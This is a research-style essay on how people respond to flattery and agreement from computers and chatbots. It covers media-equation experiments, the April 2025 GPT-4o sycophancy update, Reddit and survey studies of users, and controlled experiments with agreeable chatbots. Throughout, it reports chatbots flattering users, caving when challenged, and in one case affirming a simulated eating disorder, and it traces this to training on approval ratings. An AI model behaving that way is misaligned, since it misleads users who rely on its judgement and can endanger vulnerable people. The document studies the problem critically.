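When a speaker is equally agreeable to everyone, onlookers cannot object to unequal treatment. A chatbot that agrees with all its users is in roughly this position. Users may see through the agreement and discount it, but they are unlikely to find the chatbot being rude to someone less important.

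## Praise and adjustment from computers and robots

The visitor has motives, even if the shop owner misjudges them. People praised by a computer may doubt that it has any. If they reward goodwill and punish ingratiation only in speakers they think capable of either, a computer's compliments should hardly affect them.

### Praise that people knew was meaningless

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested this with 41 people who worked on a task with a computer. Chiasson (2004), in a thesis reviewing this research, describes the task as a guessing game in which participants suggested questions to improve the program. One group received praise presented as sincere, a second received praise they knew was unrelated to the quality of their work, and a third received plain feedback.

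The people who knew the praise was meaningless reported a better mood than those who received plain feedback. They also thought they had performed better, rated the interaction more favourably and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses were similar to those of the people who received sincere praise.

Participants' higher opinion of the computer is a form of liking, which flattery between people often increases too. Their higher opinion of their own performance is more surprising, because they knew the praise was no evidence of it. Perhaps the praise cheered them up, and cheerful people judge most things more kindly, including themselves.

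The experiment had about 14 people in each group, which gave it only about an even chance of detecting a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation. Sincere praise could therefore have worked noticeably better without the researchers finding out. Every participant dealt with a computer, so the conclusion that flattery from a computer works like flattery from a person depends on a comparison with older experiments on people.

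Participants had reason to think the praise was uninformative but not that it was self-serving. The computer was like Jones and Wortman's speaker who is pleasant to everyone, whom listeners should neither like more nor resent for it. Fogg and Nass therefore tested whether people discount meaningless praise, and found that they discount it less than they should. Participants might have reacted differently if they had thought the program was praising them to sell them something.

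People seem able to discount feedback from a computer when they want to. Chiasson reports that participants felt worse about themselves and the computer after criticism they thought was warranted, but dismissed criticism they knew was random. This supports Vonk's idea that people accept flattery because it helps them think well of themselves. Likewise, chatbot users might mainly remember how developers train these systems when they dislike a reply.

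### Later experiments with flattering computers

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Chiasson and Gutwin (2005), in *Testing the media equation with children*, repeated the praise experiment and another on teamwork. They found no evidence of a significant effect on children, and adults responded in only a few cases. But Chiasson also describes a study in which a computer asked children aged eight to ten about a story they had read. Children who received praise liked the computer more, and thought they were more capable, than those who received neutral comments.

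In a 2004 experiment by Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles, flattery from a computer worked on experienced computer users but not on inexperienced ones, as Johnson and Gardner (2005) report in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*. The experienced users tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, felt better for the praise and judged the computer's performance more favourably. Most computer users in an informal survey by the three researchers expected experienced users to be less likely to treat a computer like a person.

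Experience with computers evidently does not protect people from flattery. However, people can use computers for years without learning why a particular program compliments them, so this experiment doesn't show that knowing the reason would be useless.

Experienced users can also respond more negatively to a computer when it is on their team. In their 2005 experiment, Johnson and Gardner put some students in teams that included a computer. Experienced users in these teams rated the computer's information 4.6 on average, compared with 5.8 in teams of people only and 6.1 among those working alone. Their final answers were also further from the computer's suggestions. Johnson and Gardner think these students accepted the computer as a team member and then judged it harshly, as groups sometimes do with a member who lets them down. However, the experienced group had only 28 students, and the differences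 appeared only when the researchers analysed that group separately.

Praise may also make people respect a computer less. In *Criticism or Praise* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004), people who received criticism as text thought the computer was more intelligent and reported feeling more motivated and able themselves. Johnson and Gardner similarly cite evidence that a computer that criticises others seems smarter than one that praises them. People might therefore like a flattering computer but prefer to rely on a critical one.

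All these computers followed simple scripts. A present-day chatbot can praise a particular sentence in a user's letter, which makes the praise look like a judgement of the work and harder to dismiss as automatic. Flattery's effect on people's view of themselves has a modern counterpart. Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic replies about personal disputes made people surer that they were in the right.

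### Robots that adjust too much

Praise is closer to agreeing with an opinion than to matching a style. The most relevant study of style adjustment by machines is *When in doubt, lay it out*, which Chad Edwards, Autumn Edwards and Varun Rijhwani published in 2023. They compared social robots that overaccommodated (adjusted too much) with ones that underaccommodated (adjusted too little). According to Giles and Gardikiotis, people saw the overaccommodating robots as more accommodating and therefore evaluated them more positively.

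Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that excessive adjustment may look like an effort to suit the listener, even if the result isn't quite right. This would extend the Montreal finding about effort to machines, but there are other possible explanations. A listener can ignore extra explanation from a robot, but may be stuck if it explains too little. People may also be less likely to feel talked down to by a robot than by a person, because overexplaining can suggest that a person has a low opinion of them but may just make a robot seem badly programmed.

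The comparison is also between two kinds of poor adjustment, so it gives no reason to think that people prefer too much adjustment to the right amount. Nor does it give any reason to think that they would welcome too much agreement, since a robot can explain something three times without telling anyone that they are right.

Matching the listener does not always help a machine either. The editorial *Socially, culturally and contextually aware robots* describes an experiment by Obremski and colleagues in which German speakers were more negative towards a virtual robot that spoke English with a German accent, although earlier studies had found that people preferred an accent like their own. The German speakers may have expected a machine to speak standard English, and so heard the accent as a fault.

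People may also react differently to hidden personalisation than to settings they choose themselves. Giles and Gardikiotis cite 2010 research by Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe in which people with more digital skill preferred to choose their own settings, while those with less skill preferred personalisation by the system. Skilled users may value control more, or they may be more suspicious of what a system does on its own.

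A user who sets a chatbot to be warm and encouraging knows why it is encouraging, so they have little reason to question the motive or resent the encouragement. But they also have less reason to treat it as evidence, because they asked for it. Users who discover that a chatbot has been adapting to them without their knowledge may wonder whom the adaptation was meant to benefit.

### Three readings of a machine's motives

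People may respond socially to a machine's agreement, whatever they know about the machine. They may instead attribute the agreement to the company behind it, or see the machine as a mechanism without any motive.

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that people respond socially to media, drawing on 35 studies in which computers, television and other media took the place of real people and places. Chiasson explains that people respond to social behaviour automatically because, for most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person or at least alive. They can suppress the response if they stop to think, but nobody can do that all the time.

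The random praise experiment is good evidence for this reading, because what participants knew should have made the praise ineffective. Other experiments found similar behaviour. In one that Chiasson describes, people rated a computer tutor more favourably when they answered the questionnaire on the tutor's own computer than on paper or another computer, as if they were being polite. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one, and saw signs that people also retaliated against unhelpful computers.

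People who respond socially to a machine can still penalize it for seeming to ingratiate. If they apply social rules to computers, they may also apply the rules about flatterers. Chiasson reports that people reacted to a computer's self-praise as they would to a person's self-praise, which often arouses suspicion, and liked a computer tutor more when a second computer praised it. So people may take account of who benefits from the praise even when their social response is automatic.

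Schechtman found important differences between how participants behaved in conversations with computer programs and in conversations with what they believed were people, which is evidence that knowing a partner is a machine changes people's behaviour. People's social responses to machines are therefore unlikely to be identical to their social responses to other people.

On the second reading, the motive belongs to the people behind the machine. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, argues that computers inherit intentions from the people who make them, provide them to others, or choose to use them. For a chatbot in an online shop, the intention might be the developer's wish to please users, the shop's wish to sell bowls, or the customer's own wish for encouragement.

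Critics of Reeves and Nass proposed something similar, arguing that people who seem to respond to a computer are really responding to its programmer. Chiasson replies that participants said they had not thought about the programmer, and that they treated two computers as separate individuals even when they believed the same person had programmed both. The second point is not conclusive, because a customer can treat two shop assistants as different people and still distrust them both for working on commission. The programmers in those experiments were also anonymous, whereas many chatbot users know which company made the chatbot and that the company wants them to return.

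In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found in nine studies that people think about AI in social terms and see systems as warmer when the systems' interests align with human ones. This is some of the best evidence that a machine's apparent aims affect how people feel about it, although people may attribute those aims to the machine, its maker or both.

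The third reading is that people see a mechanism with no motive at all. Experiments by a researcher named Scott-Sharoni, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, give it some support. In one, people were less likely to change their answers to match an AI agent's if they thought the agent more humanlike. In a second, participants made moral judgements with an AI voice agent, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people.

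An earlier experiment suggests otherwise. In *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), people played a trivia game with a computer that used either recorded human speech or synthetic speech. They followed the computer's suggestions more when it used human speech, but the human voice did not make flattery more effective. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people respond to flattery because a computer seems human. Synthetic speech may have sounded worse in 2010 than it does now, so part of the human voice's advantage could have come from sound quality.

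A user who sees a chatbot as a mechanism has no reason to resent it but can still be misled by it. A bathroom scale has no wish to please anyone, but if the manufacturer sets it to read three kilograms low, many people will like its incorrect readings. A user who thinks machines are objective may therefore give a chatbot's agreement too much weight. Users who know that the chatbot tends to agree should give its agreement less weight.

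The three readings lead to different expectations about how people will receive a chatbot's agreement.

| How the user reads the agreement | Liking | Trust | Agreement as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a social response would have it | Rises, unless the agreement seems ingratiating | Depends on much the same cues as with people | Counts much as a person's agreement would |
| As something the company wants | Depends on the user's view of the company | Falls where the company's interests conflict with the user's | Loses value if the company gains by it |
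| As the output of a mechanism | Changes little | Depends on how reliable the mechanism seems | Counts for a lot if the mechanism seems objective, and little if it seems biased |

One person could switch between these readings within an hour, perhaps enjoying a compliment, remembering the company when an advertisement appears, and blaming the software for a mistake. Chiasson cites research in which most people attributed some kind of decisions or intentions to computers, so the third reading may be hard to hold consistently.

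### What users' own convergence can show

In the 1973 Montreal experiment, listeners showed their appreciation partly by accommodating to the speaker in return. But people also repeat words and sentence patterns simply because they have just read them, an effect psychologists call priming, so users who start to write more like a chatbot aren't necessarily showing appreciation. *Who Accommodates Whom* points out that a chatbot can prime users without having any social motivation.

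A user who picks up a chatbot's phrasing is therefore not necessarily rewarding it for goodwill. *Mind the Style* (2026) adds that a chatbot's style may change how people rate a conversation without changing how they write, and that it is unclear whether people accommodate to chatbots at all in short, task-focused exchanges.

### The Montreal conditions applied to a chatbot

The Montreal experiments suggest that listeners consider a speaker's effort, ability and freedom to choose. A chatbot adjusts with little visible effort. It can answer a French question in French as quickly as an English one, without seeming to struggle for words. In the Montreal calculation, a and b are both close to 1, because a system with no goodwill toward the user would still reply in French. Replying in French therefore earns the chatbot almost no credit for goodwill, although users may credit the company with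 the work of supporting their language.

Users also know that a chatbot can match them, which should make its failures harder to excuse. An English Canadian who answered a French question in English might have known no French, but users would not assume that of a chatbot. By this reasoning, users should take a chatbot's adjustments for granted and mind when they are missing. The findings on Edwards and colleagues' robots fit this pattern. People may have marked down the robots that adjusted too little, assuming a robot could easily do more, rather than given the others credit for trying.

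This applies mainly to style. Users can see that a chatbot can match their vocabulary, but they often cannot tell whether it can judge their business plan. They may excuse a bad answer as ignorance when the chatbot had enough information to disagree but agreed anyway.

Some chatbots are under something very like the third condition, outside pressure. A shop can give its chatbot written instructions to be cheerful and never criticise a product. Without them, the chatbot might be much more frank. A customer who learns of the instructions can reason as the Montreal listeners did about a speaker who had to use French, and conclude that the cheerfulness reveals very little about the chatbot.

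### Why training is not like an order

Approval training resembles outside pressure in that the developer applied it and the chatbot had no say in it, but it differs because it shapes the chatbot's own tendencies. When the Montreal listeners learned that pressure had determined a speaker's language, they could assume that the pressure had hidden the speaker's own feelings, which might be friendly or hostile. Removing the training would not uncover what the chatbot "really" thinks.

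Users talk to a model that the developer made by further training an original model. Someone could argue that the original model is the independent speaker, but it is not running in the background and producing a different assessment of the user's letter.

A company's choice of salespeople is a closer comparison. Suppose that half of its new recruits are pleasers and half are independent judges, with the same habits of approval as in the earlier example. The company never tells them what to say, but it keeps only those whom customers rate highly. As a result, 90% of the pleasers and 30% of the independent judges stay. The share of pleasers among the remaining staff is

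0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

A shop owner who learns about this policy should become more suspicious of any salesperson from the company, because the chance that they are a pleaser has risen from 50% to 75%. If the salesperson approves of the owner's plan, the chance that the plan is good rises to 55%, compared with 59% when pleasers and independent judges were equally common.

Suppose instead that a rule requires all salespeople to approve every plan. The owner then learns nothing from a salesperson's approval, either about the plan or about the salesperson. The chance that the plan is good stays at 50%, as does the chance that the salesperson is a pleaser. (These figures are also invented.) Selection, by contrast, leaves the approval with some value as evidence but makes the speaker look more like a pleaser.

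Approval training is more like selection than an order, because it changes how likely different kinds of reply are without dictating any particular one. A trained chatbot's disagreement can therefore still be informative. If a salesperson from the selective company rejects the plan, the chance that the plan is good falls to 26%, nearly as low as after a rejection from a judge known to be independent.

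The owner may still not blame the salesperson, who didn't choose the company's policy. Users could similarly excuse a chatbot for agreeing too readily and go on liking it, while trusting it less and giving its agreement less weight. Listeners in the 1976 experiment excused the speaker because of pressure. Users may still excuse a chatbot because of its training, even though they have learned something unfavourable about how it tends to behave.

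Whether a trained tendency is suspect depends on which behaviour the training rewarded, and training need not reward agreement. Parents and teachers shape people's characters too, and nobody thinks a woman's kindness is fake because she learned it from her mother. It would be different if she had learned to say whatever pleased the person in front of her.

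## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what users said about agreement

In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise its users so lavishly that its developer, OpenAI, withdrew the update responsible within days. OpenAI then published two explanations of why the chatbot had praised and agreed with users so much, and in both it named users' feedback as part of the cause.

### An unannounced update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not draw attention to it, but users noticed and started testing the model. In one test, described in the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

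By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On 30 April, Willison (2025), a software blogger, called the episode "a big story" and said he had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

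In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The statement did not satisfy one user, who complained in a forum thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. OpenAI had described the update as an attempt to improve the model's personality. The user replied: "That's not refinement. That's manipulation."

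The second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and gave more detail about the training. OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, which cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that these changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

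This claim is narrower than the conclusion many people drew, that chatbots flatter us because we reward flattery. According to OpenAI, a different part of the same training had been restraining the flattery. Users who accept this account have reason to think that the balance between signals matters and can change without notice.

### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

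The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem. It relied on comparisons between replies, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings, so if it had learned to win approval, it would naturally do well in the trial.

Targets of flattery tend to be less suspicious of it than onlookers, which may also have contributed. People in the trial received the praise themselves, whereas the expert testers were looking for faults and people who read about the update in the news were judging praise addressed to somebody else. OpenAI's explanation is that it paid too little attention to how people's reactions develop over time. Both explanations could be true, since people may enjoy a compliment at first and find the same compliment irritating a few days later.

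### What Noshin and colleagues counted

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how users talk about a chatbot's agreement. It examines r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members and no connection to OpenAI.

Many people complain about flattery without using the word "sycophancy", so the researchers extracted 1,541 key phrases from 21 papers on the subject. They kept the 73 that a language model rated close enough in meaning to "sycophancy", and on 1 January 2026 they searched the community for each one. Limiting the results to the second half of 2025 left 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 people. The researchers read a selection closely, marked recurring ideas with 138 initial codes, and grouped these into themes such as harmless flattery and custom prompts.

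They estimated how common each theme was by counting posts and comments that contained words from a list for that theme. The table converts their main percentages into approximate counts, assuming each is a share of all 144,016 posts and comments.

| Theme | Share of discussions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour | 9.96% | 14,300 |
| Serious concern | 9.46% | 13,600 |
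| Custom prompts or instructions to reduce it | 7.97% | 11,500 |
| Addiction | 1.4% | 2,000 |
| Loss of trust | 1.29% | 1,900 |
| Training on human feedback as the main cause | 0.05% | 70 |

The 9.46% expressing serious concern is a share of the 144,016 items collected, not of ChatGPT users or of those who had noticed the flattery. Many of these items probably had nothing to do with sycophancy, because some of the 73 search terms were as general as "letter", "press", "upset" and "conversation", and each matching post brought in all its comments. The percentages are therefore probably too low as shares of the relevant discussion. Using word lists can also lead to a complaint being counted as positive, as when someone writes that they would love ChatGPT to stop complimenting them.

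The low figure for trust is particularly uncertain, because people can describe losing trust without using the word. One user wrote that ChatGPT gave in whenever they pushed back, even though they weren't always right, so they couldn't rely on its evaluations. Noshin and colleagues paraphrased the quoted posts to protect the people who wrote them. The close reading shows what kinds of reaction people had more reliably than the percentages show how many people had them.

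### How users tested for agreement

Some users recognised sycophancy from the wording alone, such as a reply that opened by calling an ordinary question phenomenal. Others tested for it. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas and reported that it supported every one.

This is a good test. In the shop owner's case, a pleaser approves 90% of bad plans and an independent judge approves 30%. If the speaker approves a plan the owner knows is bad, the chance that the speaker is a pleaser rises from 50% to 75%, compared with 63% for a plan of unknown quality. If the speaker approves a second bad plan, it reaches 90%. But the owner has to know that the plan is bad, so the test works best on subjects where the owner least needs advice.

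Another method was to ask the same question in different ways and see whether the answer changed. People noticed ChatGPT reversing itself on subjects from dental care to car repairs. *超七成受访者曾被AI“哄”得很舒服* (王, 2026), a report in China Youth Daily, describes a woman it calls Liu Neng, who told a chatbot about a dispute with her boyfriend. The chatbot found fault with him. When she described the dispute from his side, it found fault with her. She didn't need to know who was right to see that the chatbot supported whoever was asking, so its answers were no evidence either way.

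Users also compared ChatGPT with other chatbots and with its own earlier versions, which they may misremember. One Reddit user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became overly agreeable, but OpenAI withdrew a version from late April for being too agreeable.

### Training, profit, manners or the user's own words

Some users gave explanations based on training, which were close to OpenAI's own. One blamed training for approval, and another blamed the text that models learn from, because people-pleasing is common in it. These users tended to see sycophancy as an unintended by-product, which leaves little reason for resentment.

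Only about 0.05% of the discussions named reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main cause, although OpenAI had published its account months earlier and others had repeated it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, explained sycophancy to a general audience as the pursuit of human approval. Some people may have made the same point in plainer words that the word list missed. Still, the technical explanation seems to have been much less familiar than the flattery.

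Many users thought instead that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people using it, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One compared it to social media, which also tries to hold people's attention. On this view, the agreement is ingratiation by the company. Plenty of people are ready to believe this about AI companies. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of Americans said they had little or no trust in these companies to do what is best for their users.

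One user blamed the sycophancy on what they said was GPT-4o's old system prompt, which told it to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". Read literally, that is an instruction to converge in style, but the user treated it as if a chatbot that copied people's tone would also adopt their opinions. OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt, so instructions evidently had some influence, but the company's explanation of the cause focuses on training.

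Politeness hardly appears as a separate explanation. Noshin and colleagues have no category for it, and the signs of it are indirect. Some users wrote to ChatGPT in a cold, technical tone to discourage it from following social conventions, which suggests that they saw at least some of the praise as politeness. Jones and Wortman expected that a remark the occasion seems to call for would barely change how much the listener likes the speaker. That fits the reactions of users who found the compliments irritating but harmless.

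Finally, some users blamed themselves or each other. They said ChatGPT mirrors the opinion and mood it receives, or that everyone's habits shaped its behaviour. One gave the example of asking whether bananas cause allergies while mentioning that you felt ill after eating one, which will make the chatbot lean towards a yes. Asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas doesn't reveal which answer you want. The shop owner can also question the visitor without hinting at a preferred answer.

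Liu Neng's explanation doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. She told China Youth Daily that the chatbot was trying to improve its relationship with her, not her relationship with her boyfriend. People attribute the same motive to an ingratiating friend, and she did not mention a company.

Someone who blames the company's wish for profit ought to distrust ChatGPT more than someone who blames their own leading question. But Noshin and colleagues did not compare the reactions of people who gave different explanations, so their study cannot show whether the attributed motive affected how people reacted.

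### Workarounds, distrust and comfort

The most common practical response was to give ChatGPT different instructions. Users told it to challenge faulty reasoning or act as a critic, or asked it what they were overlooking. Several thought the wording mattered, and one claimed that starting an instruction with "Be" rather than "You are" had made the replies much more robotic.

Telling a chatbot to find fault can produce useful objections, but it also makes the criticism weaker evidence that a plan is bad, because the chatbot will probably find fault with good plans too. The user still has to judge whether each objection is valid.

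Other people learned to skip the compliments and read only the answer. This doesn't help when the answer is wrong because it follows the user's opinion. Some moved to competing chatbots, and one was pleased when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, called their offensive joke rude. A few stopped using AI for anything personal.

In the clearest case of agreement losing its value as evidence, a user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. The user lost all confidence in the project and gave it up after learning that other people regarded the people-pleasing as intentional. By the shop owner's arithmetic this was an overreaction, because discovering the flattery should only return confidence to its level before the praise. The user also said they felt foolish, and shame could explain the rest of the drop.

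Many others valued the validation, including people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some of them said ChatGPT had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. A user who worked in mental health argued that GPT-4o did more than compliment people, because it acknowledged how hard it had been for someone to ask for help. Another user compared it to the psychologist Carl Rogers's "unconditional positive regard", the principle that a therapist should accept a client without judgement.

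A person in distress may want only kindness from a conversation, and whether they are right may not come up. Kindness is harder to separate from that question when the same conversation turns to a decision. One user discussed an article about a woman going through a divorce who found ChatGPT's support helpful although it never challenged her, and another replied that this was what she needed. If she was also deciding whether to sell the house, she needed an honest assessment of that choice as well.

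### The protest when GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had deliberately made less sycophantic. Many users welcomed the change, Lin reports in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, but others said they were grieving. They protested on several platforms, using the hashtag #Keep4o on X. According to Willison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 8 August to bring the old model back for paying subscribers, and announced on 12 August that it had returned.

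Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories, and attachment appeared in about two-thirds of the rest. People called GPT-4o a friend, a safe haven or a source of comfort during depression. One user complained that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions and did not care whether the new model was smarter.

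By then GPT-4o's reputation was widely known. Futurism quotes Altman's promise of a GPT-5 that would be warmer "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that users named GPT-4o's supportive, even complimentary style as part of its appeal. Some protesters had evidently heard the criticism, since one post insisted that the bond between people and AI was neither a bug nor a flaw. However, Lai did not measure how many protesters knew about the April update, so their awareness is inferred from the publicity.

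The protest is weaker evidence that users liked flattery than it may seem. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier, so the protesters were not asking for that version. Many also objected to losing the choice, and people can object to that without having enjoyed the flattery. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of attachment.

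The #Keep4o protesters credited GPT-4o with the warmth and blamed OpenAI for the cruelty. One described the model as a source of trust and healing, while another told Altman that removing it was a good way to lose users' trust forever. By contrast, Reddit users who suspected a commercial motive distrusted the chatbot's friendliness because of the company's interests. So distrust of a company does not always spread to its chatbot, and someone who sees the chatbot as a friend may see the company as an outsider.

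The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, and Fortune (2026) reported renewed opposition. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from between August 2025 and the end of March 2026.

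### What surveys can say about awareness

People who post about a chatbot's flattery are unlikely to be typical of those who use it. The Reddit discussions involved at most 54,014 people, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more familiar with technology than average, according to Noshin and colleagues. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. People who never noticed the agreement had no reason to write about it, so online discussions leave them out, whereas researchers on mirroring used to leave out participants who noticed the copying.

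Surveys reach some of these quieter users. In December 2025, Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, interview 80,508 users. The interview included an open-ended question about whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 10.8% raised a concern about sycophancy, compared with 26.7% who mentioned unreliability. The sycophancy figure is close to the 9.46% from Reddit, but the Reddit figure is a share of posts and comments rather than people. The survey figure probably understates awareness, since someone can know that chatbots flatter people without counting it among their main worries. But everyone interviewed was an active user who chose to take part, and such people may know more than most.

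In a China Youth Daily survey of 1,334 people in November 2026, 74.8% said that AI had at some point "coaxed" them into feeling good, including 27.1% who often felt this way. About half (50.6%) had heard from a chatbot that their view was completely right or very insightful, 45.7% had seen one back down as soon as they questioned it, and 24.9% had seen one go along with an obvious mistake.

Asked about the effects of constant agreement, 50.2% of respondents expected it to distort feedback and deprive them of objective advice, while 32.0% mentioned quick comfort when they were sad. If the survey's percentages cover the full sample, at least a quarter of respondents had enjoyed being coaxed and also expected constant agreement to distort feedback. This is direct evidence that the same person can like a chatbot's agreement and doubt its value.

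People who doubt a chatbot's agreement in general may not doubt it at the time. One woman told the newspaper that a chatbot had repeatedly assured her she was right in a disagreement with a colleague and encouraged her to stand firm. The colleague's method later proved more workable. An earlier article, *AI进入大学生社交圈* (刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026), describes a student who thought that AI naturally sides with whoever is asking and that its sympathy was self-interested. She still enjoyed talking to it, because it comforted her when her boyfriend lectured her about studying.

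Neither Anthropic nor China Youth Daily asked people whether they believe chatbots tell users what they want to hear, and nobody seems to have surveyed comparable groups on that question in both 2025 and 2026. It is reasonable to infer from news coverage, OpenAI's statements and the volume of discussion that awareness has grown, but nobody has measured how fast, or how many people who know about the flattery also know that training on human approval can cause it.

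## Experiments with agreeable chatbots whose users were not warned

People who complain about a chatbot's flattery have already noticed it. To learn about those who haven't, researchers can give some users an agreeable chatbot and others a less agreeable one, and tell neither group about the difference.

### Agreement on questions of fact

In an early experiment of this kind, agreement reduced trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to affirm everything the user said and never correct a mistake. Participants gave a first answer, checked it with their chatbot and then gave a final answer, but checking was optional after the first question. Of the 50 participants with standard ChatGPT, 47 used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions,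 compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

Carro showed the correct answers to half of each group, to find out whether people objected to the agreement itself or only to the errors it led to. Among users of the agreeable version, trust measured by questionnaire fell significantly only for those who saw the correct answers. Of those who did not see them, 16 followed the chatbot on every question, but 15 of the 16 said afterwards that its answers were not reliable or accurate. Twelve put this down to its tendency to agree with them. They may have followed it anyway because keeping their own answer was easy.

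About 38% of the agreeable group said they would keep using chatbots under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or other instructions. They seem to have blamed the experimental setup rather than chatbots in general, much as the Montreal listeners excused a speaker who was under outside pressure.

The chatbot's agreement in this experiment was unusually easy to spot. Carro acknowledges that it was exaggerated, so it is unclear whether the gushing tone or the false confirmation put people off. People who guess a month also know they are guessing, so enthusiastic praise seems suspicious. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner usually has a firmer opinion and no answer to check it against.

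### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that agreement increased trust in two experiments on such quarrels. Their 2026 journal version, which has the same title, adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the most lifelike of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four written dilemmas and read a single reply. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be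 in the wrong, so a reply that sided with the writer contradicted the members' judgment.

The table gives the estimated effect of receiving agreement instead of disagreement. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Written dilemmas, varying style (804 people) | Written dilemmas, varying source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
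| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The chatbot's agreement changed people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the chatbot. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose chatbot had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed.

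The measure of moral trust is especially relevant because it comes close to measuring what motives people attributed to the chatbot. Participants rated how moral, truthful, considerate and genuine the chatbot was, and how much integrity and goodwill it had. Cheng and colleagues combined the six ratings, so the rise in moral trust does not prove that people found the agreeing chatbot more genuine in particular. Still, the result shows no sign of an ingratiation penalty, since a user who suspected flattery should have rated the chatbot lower on several of these items.

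Participants called the agreeing chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as the disagreeing one. In the first two experiments, 7% of people who received agreement mentioned objectivity in their written reflections, compared with 8% of those who received disagreement, and the difference was not significant. In the live chats, fewer than a tenth of the agreeing chatbot's messages raised the other person's point of view. A user could read every message carefully and not notice that this point of view was mostly missing.

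These results are hard to interpret mainly because no group received a neutral reply. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The disagreeing chatbot told people that they had behaved badly, and resentment at that may explain some of the difference in trust. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeing version did. The live experiment therefore compares something like an ordinary chatbot with an unusually critical one. It shows that people prefer the ordinary one, but not that they would welcome even more agreement.

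### Warm wording and a human label

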